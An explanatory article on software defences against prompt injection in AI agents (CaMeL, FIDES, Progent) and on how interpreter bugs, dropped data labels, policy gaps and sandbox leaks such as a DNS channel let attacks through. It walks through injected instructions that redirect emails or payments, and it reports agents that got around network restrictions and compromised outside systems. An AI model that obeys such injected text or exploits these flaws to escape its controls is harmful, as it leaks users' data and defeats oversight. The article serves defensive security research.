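# Implementation bugs in the interpreters and policy engines that protect AI agents from prompt injection

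## How software outside the model is meant to stop prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, text that an AI system reads as data, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, makes the system follow an attacker's instructions. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. A tool is a function that a surrounding program calls at the model's request, for example to search a mailbox or pay a bill. Many developers try to train models to ignore such instructions, or filter the text before a model reads it. Others assume that the model can be fooled and put ordinary software between the model and its tools to decide which actions go ahead. The agent's security then depends on that software, so a bug in it can undo the protection.

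Suppose an employee asks an assistant to read the notes of Monday's meeting and email the budget document to the person named there. A simple agent would handle this with what *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent loop. The model receives the request and outputs a tool call. The program around it makes the call and appends the result to the conversation, and the model processes the whole conversation again before it outputs the next call. The notes therefore end up in the same text as the employee's request. If an outsider who can edit the notes has added an instruction to send the document to another address, the model must tell from the text alone which instructions are the employee's, and if it follows the outsider's, it sends the budget to the wrong person.

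The employee may never find out. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which an assistant obeys an injected instruction to forward the user's inbox, then finishes the original task as if nothing had happened.

Training a model to resist injected instructions makes it less likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it won't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security organisations, argues that persistent attackers have repeatedly bypassed defences inside the model. It recommends treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, which may run but does not set its own permissions.

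### A planner and a reader

One way to stop prompt injection is to divide the work between two models. The planner, or privileged LLM, receives the user's request and the tool descriptions but no untrusted text, and decides which tools to call. The reader model, or quarantined LLM, processes the untrusted text and cannot call tools. An injected instruction can still affect the reader model, but only by making it return a bad answer. Willison proposed this split in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, and according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), two of the best-documented designs, CaMeL and FIDES, implement it.

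In CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning) the planner writes a plan, a short Python program that says which tools to call and in what order. For the employee's request the plan might look like this, in simplified form:

```
notes     = find_file("notes of Monday's meeting")
recipient = ask_reader("Whose email address should get the budget?", notes)
budget    = find_file("budget")
send_email(to=recipient, attachment=budget)
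```

Another program, the plan interpreter, executes these lines one at a time. It tracks the data by attaching a label to every value that records where the value came from and who may receive it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) calls these labels "capabilities", as CaMeL itself does.

The first line fetches the notes, and the interpreter stores them in a variable with a label showing that they came from a file outsiders can edit. The planner never sees their text. The second line passes the notes to the reader, which returns an address. The address inherits the notes' label because the reader derived it from them. The third line fetches the budget, whose label lists, say, four people who may read it. The fourth line calls the tool that sends email. Before running that call, the interpreter submits it and the labels of its arguments to the policy engine, the software that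 decides whether a tool call may proceed.

If the notes contain the outsider's sentence, the only model that receives it is the reader model on the program's second line. The sentence cannot add a fifth line to the program, and it cannot make the assistant forward the inbox, since no line of the plan does that. But the reader model may well return the outsider's address, and running the plan exactly as written would then mail the budget to the outsider. Only the policy engine prevents this, by refusing the call because the outsider is not among the four permitted readers.

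### Control flow and data flow

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) separately defines the two protections in this example. An agent's control flow is the selection and order of its tool calls. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, depending on the values that tools return along the way. An agent has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. The term comes from systems security, where it describes programs that can only follow the execution paths a policy permits.

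Under this definition, an attacker can still influence which of the planned actions the assistant takes. If the plan is to email the budget immediately when it is marked urgent in the notes, and to save a draft otherwise, whoever writes the notes picks the branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation, because both branches came from the user's request.

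Data flow concerns the values that the agent passes to its tools. In a data-flow attack, the adversary leaves the plan unchanged but influences what the reader returns, so that a legitimate call does something unauthorised, such as sending the budget to the outsider's address. Control-flow integrity does not prevent this. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore call an agent "CaMeL-secure" under a policy *S* only if it has control-flow integrity and the system also enforces *S* on all tool calls. With an empty policy, being CaMeL-secure is equivalent to having control-flow integrity, so the agent could still send the budget to the outsider.

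Policies also block only what their rules forbid. The outsider in the example cannot receive the budget but could have it sent to the wrong one of the four permitted readers, which breaks no rule about who may see it. A stricter policy could refuse any recipient whose address comes from the notes, but it would also refuse the legitimate request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues incidentally measured how much control-flow integrity achieves without any policies, because they ran CaMeL with the empty policy throughout. Their benchmark divides office, banking, chat and travel tasks among several cooperating agents and plants injections in the tool results, with 949 injected cases for each model and configuration. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent ran it. All the remaining successes happened where one agent passed tool output to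 another as part of an instruction, so the second agent's planner read untrusted text.

The models in this average varied widely. Without a defense, GPT-4.1 fell for 36.1% of the attacks and GPT-5.5 for none. The authors attribute GPT-5.5's result to the attacks in the benchmark rather than to immunity, since red-teaming with attacks adapted to the target has succeeded against every frontier model tested. The figures are good evidence that a fixed plan stops the common attack of making the agent call a tool it had no reason to call, but they provide little evidence about data-flow attacks.

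On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL's protection lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planner must write code to process tool results it has not seen, so the researchers had to add the exact format of each tool's results to that tool's description.

### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the agent loop. The planner chooses one tool call at a time, so it can react to results, instead of writing a complete program in advance. To keep untrusted text away from the planner, the software around the model labels every message, argument and result. Each label records integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public or secret, or a list of permitted readers). When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than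 the conversation so far, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool or have an isolated reader model answer a question about the contents. It can also read the contents itself, but then the whole conversation takes on their label and the planner may lose access to sensitive tools.

Before each tool call, the policy engine checks the labels against the policy, and the loop aborts if the check fails. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A consequential call must depend only on trusted data, and information may leave only through channels whose audience has permission to read it. For messages, a finer variant of the first rule requires the decision to send and the recipient to come from a trusted context, but allows untrusted text, such as web search results, in the body.

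That variant blocks the email in the meeting notes example whether or not anyone has tampered with the notes, because the address comes from an untrusted file. FIDES partly solves this by letting the planner require the reader to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as the four colleagues who may see the budget. The label records this restriction. A policy may then accept the answer, because a choice among four names gives an attacker only two bits of influence and no way to supply an address. The attacker could still make the reader pick the wrong colleague.

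Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the single-agent benchmark from which Peters-Gill and colleagues built theirs. FIDES stopped every injection in the suite when it had suitable policies. When they switched off the policy checks, practical injections got through in every design they tried, including FIDES. The checks provide the protection, while hiding text in variables lets the agent complete more tasks under a strict policy.

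Progent, by Shi and colleagues, uses rules instead of labels. A checker sits between the agent and its tools, and each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is a particular address. For each requested call, the checker tries that tool's "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If none applies, it blocks the call.

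Writing such rules by hand for every request is impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model may propose changes as results come in, and by then an injection may have influenced it. Progent therefore checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. If the solver finds that the new rules allow only calls that the old rules allowed, the change takes effect automatically. A change that would allow any new call needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

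On AgentDojo, this lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both results come from a configuration deliberately set to approve every expansion.

How Progent handles the meeting notes depends on how the first set of rules treats the recipient. If those rules allow no email until the assistant has read the notes, adding an address is an expansion and someone has to approve it. If they allow email to anyone, restricting the recipient to the address found in the notes is a narrowing, which Progent applies without asking, even if the address is the outsider's. The rules check an argument's value but have no record of where it came from. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the general limit, and their threat model excludes attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires.

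### The code that has to be right

All these designs move trust from the model to other components. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the policy and the software that enforces it as parts of an agent's trusted computing base. If a design uses labels, the code that assigns and updates them is also part of the trusted computing base. The model and most tools are outside it.

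CaMeL's protection depends on its plan interpreter, its policy engine, and the policy function for each tool. Progent's also depends on third-party code, because its checker uses an existing library to match calls against rules and the Z3 solver to compare sets of rules. When a FIDES policy accepts an answer because of its format, the protection depends on the mechanism that forces the reader's answer into that format.

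The position paper warns that the model is a potential attacker of the trusted computing base, so the interfaces it can reach must withstand hostile input, just as an operating system kernel must withstand any request from a hostile program. A plan interpreter has to handle any program the planner writes and any strings the tools and the reader return, including strings an attacker may have written.

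The component that permits or rejects each action has a name of its own, the reference monitor, and the idea is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how to let people with different security clearances share one computer when some of them might be malicious and able to write programs. His panel proposed to check every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking had to meet three requirements:

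- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness can be assured. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

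Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial operating system of the time, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, which violated the second requirement. The system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to meet the third. He considered earlier successful break-ins enough evidence that the system failed the first.

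The plan interpreter in CaMeL is a reference monitor in this sense, or a large part of one. Anderson thought that a software interpreter might serve as a reference monitor for a query system, whose users cannot write their own programs. In CaMeL, however, a model writes programs in a restricted version of Python. Tallam and Miller, of SentinelAI, point out that this version keeps features that make a program hard to analyse, including exceptions, which redirect its execution, and reflection, which lets it inspect its own workings. They also observe that the case for CaMeL rests on benchmark results, with no formal verification of the interpreter. Their paper is a set of engineering proposals and reports no flaw in the code, but their objection seems fair under Anderson's third requirement.

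Every guarantee described so far, including control-flow integrity, the label checks in FIDES and the narrowing rule in Progent, therefore holds only if the enforcing code implements the design correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes its own claims conditional on correct operation of the trusted computing base, and lists accidentally introducing a bug into the reference monitor among the developer mistakes and other human failures that an architecture must allow for.

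Google's researchers published the code for CaMeL so that others could reproduce their experiments. According to SourcePulse's *camel-prompt-injection*, a third-party summary of that code, the interpreter may contain bugs and is not guaranteed to be fully secure. The summary also describes the code as a research artefact, with no bug fixes planned, that Google's vulnerability reward programme does not cover.

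## What counts as an implementation bug, and which bugs an attacker can reach

An agent that runs behind a plan interpreter or a policy engine can still send a document to the wrong person. The cause can be a bug in the enforcing code, such as an interpreter that loses its labels, or something else, such as a missing policy rule. Separating these causes matters because they need different fixes. Developers would have to patch the interpreter in the first case and write the rule in the second.

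An implementation bug occurs when the engine departs from its own stated rules and, as a result, runs a tool call that the policy forbids. The stated rules and the policy together determine whether a call is allowed, given the history of the run up to that point, including the labels that the stated rules assign to every value. The engine has such a bug if there is at least one history after which it would run a forbidden call.

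The labels in *h* are the ones the engine should have assigned, even if it recorded different ones. An interpreter that drops a label therefore has a bug even if its policy functions handle the wrong label correctly. So does an engine that executes a forged call without checking it. One failing pair is enough to count as a bug, even if nobody has found it yet. An engine may also refuse calls that the policy allows, which keeps the user's task from being finished but leaks nothing.

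### Failures that are not bugs in the engine

The budget email from the earlier example can go wrong in at least five ways:

| Failure | What happens to the budget | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation bug | The policy allows four readers, but the interpreter drops the label from a copy of the file and the outsider receives it | The engine's code |
| Policy gap | The rules cover email, but nobody wrote one for calendar invitations, which can also carry the file | The policy |
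| Design limit | Whoever edits the notes determines whether the email goes out now or waits as a draft | The design, or the claims made for it |
| Misconfiguration | An administrator has marked the folder of shared notes as trusted | The settings |
| Model's misjudgement | The notes are honest, but the reader model picks the wrong colleague | The model, or how much depends on it |

Designers of enforcement software usually exclude policy gaps from their guarantees. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants, and its guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

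A defence can still have design limits when its policy is right and its code follows that policy. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent attacks and defences, CaMeL leaves side channels open, so information can escape through something the rules do not track, such as whether or when an action happens. Several flows that the policy permits individually may also combine into one that it should have stopped. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the main defences outside the model and finds that most control actions well but handle leaks and side channels poorly.

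One example of misconfiguration comes from AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that the default role (a ready-made set of permissions) in AgentCore's starter kit gave read access to every storage bucket in the customer's account and full access to every stored secret. After Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reported findings about the default roles, Amazon added a warning that they are meant for development and testing. If a customer keeps such a role in production, the secrets can be exposed even when the permission check works exactly as specified.

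A model's misjudgement can occur inside the defence itself. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a range of defences on three benchmarks and used the logs to sort the successful attacks by cause. In one log, the user had asked for a comparison of investment portfolios, and an injected instruction made the agent try to open an account. LlamaFirewall, the defence being tested, uses a second model to audit the agent's actions. Its code worked correctly, but the auditing model approved the call because it reasoned that a new account might give access to the data.

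A successful attack on a benchmark is not, by itself, evidence of a bug. Ji and colleagues switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration, and 7.15% of the attacks on the ASB benchmark then succeeded. They attribute this to the attacker's tools in ASB, which imitate legitimate ones. If the planner chooses such a tool by mistake, the interpreter still runs the plan correctly.

### Three cases that test the definition

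One of the failures in the same logs came from Progent, which checks each call against rules about its arguments. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The model that drafts Progent's rules restricted which file the agent could read, but its rule for the payment tool allowed payments to any recipient. Text that an attacker had placed in the bill then supplied a recipient, and the payment went through.

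Progent's checker applied the rule it had, so this is a policy gap, and Ji and colleagues likewise attribute it to the set of rules and not to the framework. Their measurements support this. No attack on AgentDojo or ASB succeeded with hand-written rules, while 2.72% and 6.30% respectively succeeded with generated rules, although the same checker enforced both sets. (The comparison favors the hand-written rules, which drew on a good deal of prior knowledge about the tasks.) A model's misjudgement caused the gap by producing a wrong rule, but the engine still applied that rule as written. If a vendor had promised that its generator always restricts the recipient of a payment, the omission would be a bug in the generator, because the generator would have departed from its own specification.

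Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shipped with a similar omission. It asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that its list of exempt commands mistakenly included a network-diagnostic tool that could also leak data. Most security teams would rightly call this a vulnerability, because it exposed users. But the error was in the list, so a perfect implementation of the approval check would have failed in the same way, and testing the check against the list could not have revealed the problem.

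The hardest case is one where the stated rule changed. AgentCore, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes a Code Interpreter that runs code written by AI agents. AWS originally described the interpreter's Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust found that code in this mode could still send DNS queries, which look up the network address for a domain name. An outsider who owns a domain can run the server that answers these queries, so the queries can carry data out of the sandbox and the answers can carry data back in. Unit 42 reported the same behaviour to AWS in November 2025.

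BeyondTrust had reported it in September. AWS reproduced the problem, deployed a fix on 1 November, rolled the fix back within weeks, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said publicly that its services were operating as expected, because Sandbox mode has to reach S3, Amazon's storage service, and S3 operations depend on DNS. When BeyondTrust published in March 2026, The Hacker News noted that the issue had no CVE identifier, the standard ID for a known vulnerability, though AWS had given it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. AWS eventually blocked the channel in April 2026.

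Under the original description, this was an implementation bug, because the mode was supposed to block all external traffic but let some through. A new description can make such behaviour a design limit, but only if it covers that behaviour, and only for customers who could read it before they relied on the mode. According to *Resource management*, a page of AWS's developer guide, Sandbox mode provides "limited external network access to AWS services". A query that ends at an outsider's server is not access to an AWS service, so the leak would still be a bug under that sentence alone. However, Unit 42 quotes another passage from the guide, in which AWS states that the interpreter can "perform DNS resolution", and this passage does cover such a query.

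The rewording made no difference to an attacker, but it did tell customers that they needed another mode for full isolation. AWS's automated compliance rule for customers who require a private network, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, likewise marks Sandbox mode as non-compliant, along with the fully public mode. Similarly, a policy engine that ignores any policy that raises an error has a bug if its developers promised that it would refuse the request, and a dangerous design if they documented that it skips the policy.

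### What the attacker controls

A bug endangers users only if an attacker can trigger it. In the meeting notes example, an outsider who edits the notes controls only data values, if the design works. The interpreter runs the employee's plan and handles the outsider's text as a string. The outsider chooses the string's length, characters and format, and may be able to influence what the reader model returns. They can therefore trigger bugs in how these values are handled, such as a conversion that fails on odd input, an operation in the plan that loses a label, or a policy comparison that treats two different addresses as the same. They cannot trigger a bug that requires an unusual program, because they don't write any code.

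An attacker whose text reaches the planner has a stronger position, since the planner turns what it reads into code. The text may arrive in an error message, as Ji and colleagues saw with CaMeL, or in an instruction from another agent, as in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Simpler products have no separate planner, so the same model reads the data and writes the code. BeyondTrust demonstrated its attack with a data file that the model reads before writing code to analyse it. This attacker can aim for any program the language accepts, but still has to get a model to write it, which may take several attempts or fail.

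Direct access removes that obstacle and lets an attacker probe an engine repeatedly and observe its responses. Customers who may submit code to a shared interpreter have direct access, as does anyone who compromises a software package that the sandbox loads. BeyondTrust counted more than 270 third-party packages in AgentCore's interpreter. The model may also be the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents were running in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, with some model-level safeguards disabled. Without any outsider directing them, the agents used a shared package service to get around network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

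Suppose a bug lets a plan that combines language features in an unusual way read files belonging to the process that runs the interpreter. The outsider with the meeting notes cannot exploit it if the planner has read only the employee's request, because nothing in that request would lead the planner to write such a plan. If the outsider's text reaches the planner, the outsider could exploit the bug with some luck. A customer with direct access needs to submit only one program. The code is the same in all three cases, so an engineer who rates the bug as harmless is assuming something about who supplies the programs.

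That assumption can fail because of a different bug. If an error message carries untrusted text to the planner, an attacker who previously controlled only values can influence code, and can then reach the file-reading bug. The error-message bug may look minor when the policy engine still checks every call, and reviewers would call either bug tolerable on its own, but together they can defeat both the fixed plan and the policy.

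A flaw can matter less, however, when the attacker has more access. Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service, which gives a virtual machine its credentials, answered requests that carried no session token. In the part of AgentCore that hosts the agent's own logic and is not meant to run arbitrary code, an attacker who could only trick the agent's software into fetching a chosen address might have obtained the credentials. Requiring a token would have made that much harder. The Code Interpreter is meant to run arbitrary code, and that code can request a token, so Unit 42 did not count the missing requirement as a vulnerability in itself there. Network isolation should have kept the credentials inside that environment, but the DNS leak broke the isolation.

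### The argument from bugs

The case for treating these protections with caution can now take the form of premises and a conclusion:

1. The guarantee holds only if the enforcing code follows its stated rules.
2. Code of this kind contains bugs.
3. Attackers can reach some of those bugs.
4. Therefore the guarantee is conditional, and evidence about the code has to support it.

Designers accept that these defenses depend on correct code. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* counts the software that intercepts actions, the software that tracks where data came from and the reference monitor among its trusted components. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, gives the general argument. If a gate removes a forbidden value before the model sees it, or a validator rejects it in the model's output, then a violation requires the gate or validator to fail, or the model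 to invent the same value by itself. A proof does not remove this dependence. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that protects the memory agents keep between sessions. Its integrity theorems were checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but they cover only executions that conform to the specified interface.

The DNS leak and CaMeL's error messages, which come from two different systems, show that bugs occur in such code, but not how often. A carefully written small engine might have far fewer. Larger systems have more code that could contain bugs. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, lists services on several machines, components in the operating system's kernel, cryptographic code and language-model classifiers in its trusted computing base, and acknowledges that the whole is large.

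Researchers have to show separately for each bug that an attacker can reach it. The error-message flaw is strong evidence of reachability because it appeared in an ordinary run of AgentDojo, where the attacker controlled only the text of a restaurant review. The DNS leak is weaker evidence about plan interpreters because the attacker first needed code running in the sandbox. BeyondTrust points out that getting code to run there is normally the difficult part of an attack, but that agents which write and run code on request may make it easy.

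A user who accepts this argument should ask which code the guarantee depends on and how well anyone has checked that code. The argument does not imply that CaMeL or Progent protects badly, or that training a model to resist prompt injection would protect better.

### Bugs in code and errors in models

The best reply to the argument is that, even if all of it is true, code fails in a better way than a model does. A policy engine with a bug gives the same wrong answer to the same call after the same history, so an engineer can reproduce the bug, fix it and keep a test that detects its return. A model's failures are statistical. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that a monitor which correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made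 a hundred would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They add that engineers can formally verify conventional enforcement code, but nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy correctly.

A policy engine has a specification, so engineers can identify a bug by comparing the engine's answers with what its rules require. There is no precise statement of what a model that judges whether an action seems appropriate should answer in every case. This difference matters more than the model's randomness, which can be switched off. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that small adversarial changes to the model's input may still lead to a forbidden action.

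A judging model that reads the attacker's text is itself open to prompt injection. Ji and colleagues wrote injections addressed both to the agent and to the models that two defences use to monitor it. Without optimising the text, they raised the attack success rate from 2.07% to 5.37% against Task Shield and from 0.95% to 4.53% against MELON. A rule that compares two account numbers can't be manipulated this way, though the code around it may have other weaknesses.

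*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether rephrased injections could make a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, leak a secret through an outgoing call. With SecAlign, a method of training models to ignore injected instructions, 32.5% of the attacks still succeeded. CaMeL's separation of planner and reader prevented the leaks, because the component that read the attacker's page never held the secret. The paper cautions that SecAlign's training covered following instructions in text, not using tools, so the test took it outside its intended setting. Stronger models would probably leak less, but the protection from CaMeL's separation does not depend on how the attacker phrases the injection.

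Statistical failures are also hard to notice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines customer-service agents whose tools accept any call with valid syntax. When the model overlooks a rule and wrongly cancels a booking, the call succeeds, no error appears, and the agent may report the task as complete. A deterministic check produces an explicit refusal that someone can log, but its own bugs can be just as silent. If an interpreter has dropped a label, the check cannot distinguish the outgoing message from a permitted one.

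A flaw that the same input triggers every time also helps attackers, because whoever finds it can exploit it reliably on every installation that runs the same version. Ji and colleagues designed their attacks on structural flaws around the hypothesis that an attack fitted to such a flaw would succeed deterministically. The average attack success rate on a benchmark can therefore be near zero even when a bug lets an informed attacker succeed every time, as long as the benchmark never triggers the bug.

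Code can be tested, but someone has to do the testing and know the right answer. *ToolGuardian* (2026), whose policy engine is built on logic rules, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time. It recommends measuring which rules the tests exercise and using mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately insert errors to see whether the tests catch them.

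Fixing a bug may also take longer than the reply suggests. AWS took seven and a half months to close the DNS channel for good, and reversed one fix along the way, because a function that customers wanted depended on the same mechanism. But the final fix applied to every phrasing of the attack. The reply is right that retraining a model against known injections offers no such assurance about the next one.

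Many defences combine deterministic components with language models. Progent's checker is deterministic, but a model may write its rules, and the payment to the attacker's account followed from a rule that the model had drafted. *AgentKernel* places language-model classifiers inside the trusted computing base, where they help decide what text reaches the agent and which actions it may take. It aims either to remove them or to prove that the remaining deterministic layers would suffice without them. Until one of these is done, fixing a bug in the deterministic layers cannot guarantee the outcome of any action that a classifier's verdict decides.

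## Errors in tracking where data came from

A bug-free policy engine can still approve a forbidden call if an earlier step of the plan dropped a label. Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES therefore depend on the code that labels each new value.

### The propagation rule and noninterference

That code has to follow one rule. The result of an operation carries the combined labels of its inputs and of every condition that led the plan to perform the operation. For an operation that takes the values v1 to vn and produces r, this means:

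```
label(r) = label(v1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(vn) ⊔ pc
```

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. The combined label includes every source on either label, but only the permitted readers on both. If four people may read one file and only two of them may read another, a sentence built from both files can go only to those two. The term pc (program counter) is the combined label of the conditions the plan is currently inside.

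The purpose of the rule is to guarantee noninterference. Choose an observer L, such as the outsider. Two inputs x and y are equivalent for L, written x ~L y, if they agree on everything whose label allows L to see it. They may differ in everything else. A program P satisfies noninterference if the following holds for every observer and every pair of inputs:

```
if x ~L y and P finishes on both, then P(x) ~L P(y)
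```

Under this definition, changing only the budget cannot change anything the outsider receives. The definition covers trust as well as secrecy. If L is a component that may see only trusted data, changing the text of the notes cannot change any value labelled as trusted.

Requiring P to finish on both inputs weakens the guarantee. When an interpreter stops because a policy refused a call, the stop itself can reveal something about the data that led to the refusal. Most systems tolerate this leak because one run reveals about one bit.

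Language models complicate the definition, because the same input can produce different outputs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents and compares the probabilities of outputs instead of single outputs. If the program always finishes, equivalent inputs must give the observer exactly the same output probabilities. If the program sometimes fails to finish, the output distributions for two equivalent inputs may differ by at most the average of the program's probabilities of not finishing on each input.

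Useful agents also need exceptions to the rule, since a policy that required a trusted recipient would block the employee's own request. Garby and colleagues give their language a separate operation, *endorse*, which relabels a value as trusted, so a reviewer can find each exception in the program text.

### A toy interpreter with one wrong rule

An interpreter with six operations can show the effect of one mistake. It can write a constant, fetch a file, ask the reader model a question, insert values into a template, branch on a condition, and send an email. Constants come from the plan, and anyone may read them. A fetched file gets its label from its sharing settings, and the propagation rule determines every other label.

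Suppose the employee wants the budget figures in the body of the email instead of as an attachment. The planner writes:

```
notes     = fetch("notes of Monday's meeting")
recipient = ask("Whose email address should get the budget?", notes)
budget    = fetch("budget")
body      = format("Here are the figures: {}", budget)
send(to=recipient, body=body)
```

Suppose an outsider has edited the notes, and the reader model returns the outsider's address. The policy allows an email only if the recipient is permitted to read the body. But a bug in `format` gives its result the template's label and ignores the labels of the inserted values, so the policy can allow an email to someone who isn't permitted to read those values.

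| Line | Value | Label under the faulty rule | Label under the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `notes`: the edited notes | Source: notes. Readers: anyone | The same |
| 2 | `recipient`: the outsider's address | Sources: plan, notes. Readers: anyone | The same |
| 3 | `budget`: the figures | Source: budget file. Readers: the four colleagues | The same |
| 4 | `body`: a sentence containing the figures | Source: plan. Readers: anyone | Sources: plan, budget file. Readers: the four colleagues |
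| 5 | The email to the outsider | **Approved** | **Refused** |

The mistake happens on line 4, where `format` inserts the figures into a sentence labeled public. On line 5, the policy engine correctly applies its rule to the wrong label. The fix is to make `format` combine the template's label with the labels of all the values it inserts. The policy engine then refuses the email without any change to the policy.

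Nobody would notice this bug if nobody had tampered with the notes. The reader would return a colleague's address, both versions would send the email, and a test that checked only whether the right person received the figures would pass. The bug would show up in a noninterference test, which changes the budget and compares what the outsider receives.

CaMeL's interpreter has a similar fault. Garby and colleagues found that it treats untrusted values as trusted once they are inserted into a string literal. An attacker who controls only a value could benefit, because planners routinely build strings this way. The plans that Peters-Gill and colleagues publish use string formatting to build both the questions to the reader model and the messages to other agents.

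It is hard to tell whether CaMeL breaks its own rules here. According to Garby and colleagues, nobody has formally defined how its labels propagate, so the Python code is in effect the only statement of the rules. They write that the unexpected behaviours they found "could be regarded as bugs", which seems cautious given that the system's purpose is to keep track of untrusted data.

### Missing rules, containers and shared objects

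An interpreter may also have no rule for some operations, a particular risk with a language like Python, which has many string methods, conversions and library functions. If the interpreter treats the result of an operation without a rule as public and trusted by default, every overlooked operation removes labels. If the result instead inherits the labels of all the inputs, or if the interpreter refuses to run the operation, the oversight may block a legitimate task but does not leak data.

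Garby and colleagues treat any constant written without a label as public and trusted, which is safe in their language because every evaluation rule propagates existing labels.

Containers such as lists and records can have a single label for the whole container or a separate label for each item. A single label is simpler, but one untrusted item then makes every other item untrusted. Labeling each item lets a list of addresses mix trusted and untrusted ones, but the list still needs its own label because its length may reveal information. A bug arises when a check reads only the list's label. If a list is labeled public but contains a secret budget, any tool that receives the list also receives the budget.

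Garby and colleagues' interpreter avoids this by collecting every label inside a value, however deeply nested, and combining them into one before adding the value to the model's prompt.

Mixed containers can cause failures even when the labels are correct. *All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us* (Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a server that receives two numbers and returns the larger. A client sends it a pair that is labelled public but contains secret numbers. The server accepts the pair, compares the numbers, and tries to return a secret one over a public channel. The check correctly blocks this, but in most systems with such checks at the time, a violation ended the whole program, so one bad request shut the server down. The paper calls this a poison-pill attack. It leaks no data, but an agent that stops at every violation may be vulnerable to the same kind of disruption.

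An interpreter that stores labels by name can mislabel data when two names refer to the same object. Suppose a plan creates an empty list called `files`, gives the same list a second name, `attachments`, and then adds the budget to `files`. The budget is now in `attachments` too, but the interpreter raises only the label of `files` and leaves `attachments` labeled public. Any plan that changes a list after naming it twice could trigger this bug without an attacker's help.

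The interpreter can prevent this error by attaching the label to the list itself, or by making values unchangeable, so that adding an item creates a new list. Garby and colleagues' language makes ordinary values unchangeable. In the core language, only the conversation with the model changes, and it has its own label.

### Information carried by branches

Data can also leak without being copied, through what is called an implicit flow. Suppose a plan emails the fixed sentence "We are over budget" only if the figures in a file exceed some limit. Anyone may read the sentence, but receiving it reveals something about the file, which only four people may read. To prevent this leak, the interpreter adds the condition's label to pc while the branch runs, which restricts the email to those four readers. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL blocks the email in a similar example with an account balance.

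An interpreter that labels only the assignments it executes misses a leak that can occur when a branch changes a variable. Suppose the plan sets `status` to "within budget", changes it to "over budget" if the figures exceed the limit, and uses it later. If the figures exceed the limit, the interpreter makes the change inside the branch and gives `status` the budget's label. Otherwise, it skips the branch and `status` stays public, although its value now reveals that the budget is within the limit.

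If the plan then emails `status` to the outsider, the policy engine refuses in one case and approves in the other, which still looks like the one-bit leak that the definition allows. Garby and colleagues show that adding a second variable removes the refusal, so both versions of the run finish normally and whether the email arrives reveals the secret. They trace this problem in CaMeL to work by Fenton in 1974, about fifty years earlier.

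An outsider who controls only values cannot add this pattern to a plan, but a planner may produce it in ordinary code, because programs often set a default and then change it under some condition. The fault also affects trust labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that a variable can remain labelled as trusted when its value depends on an untrusted condition.

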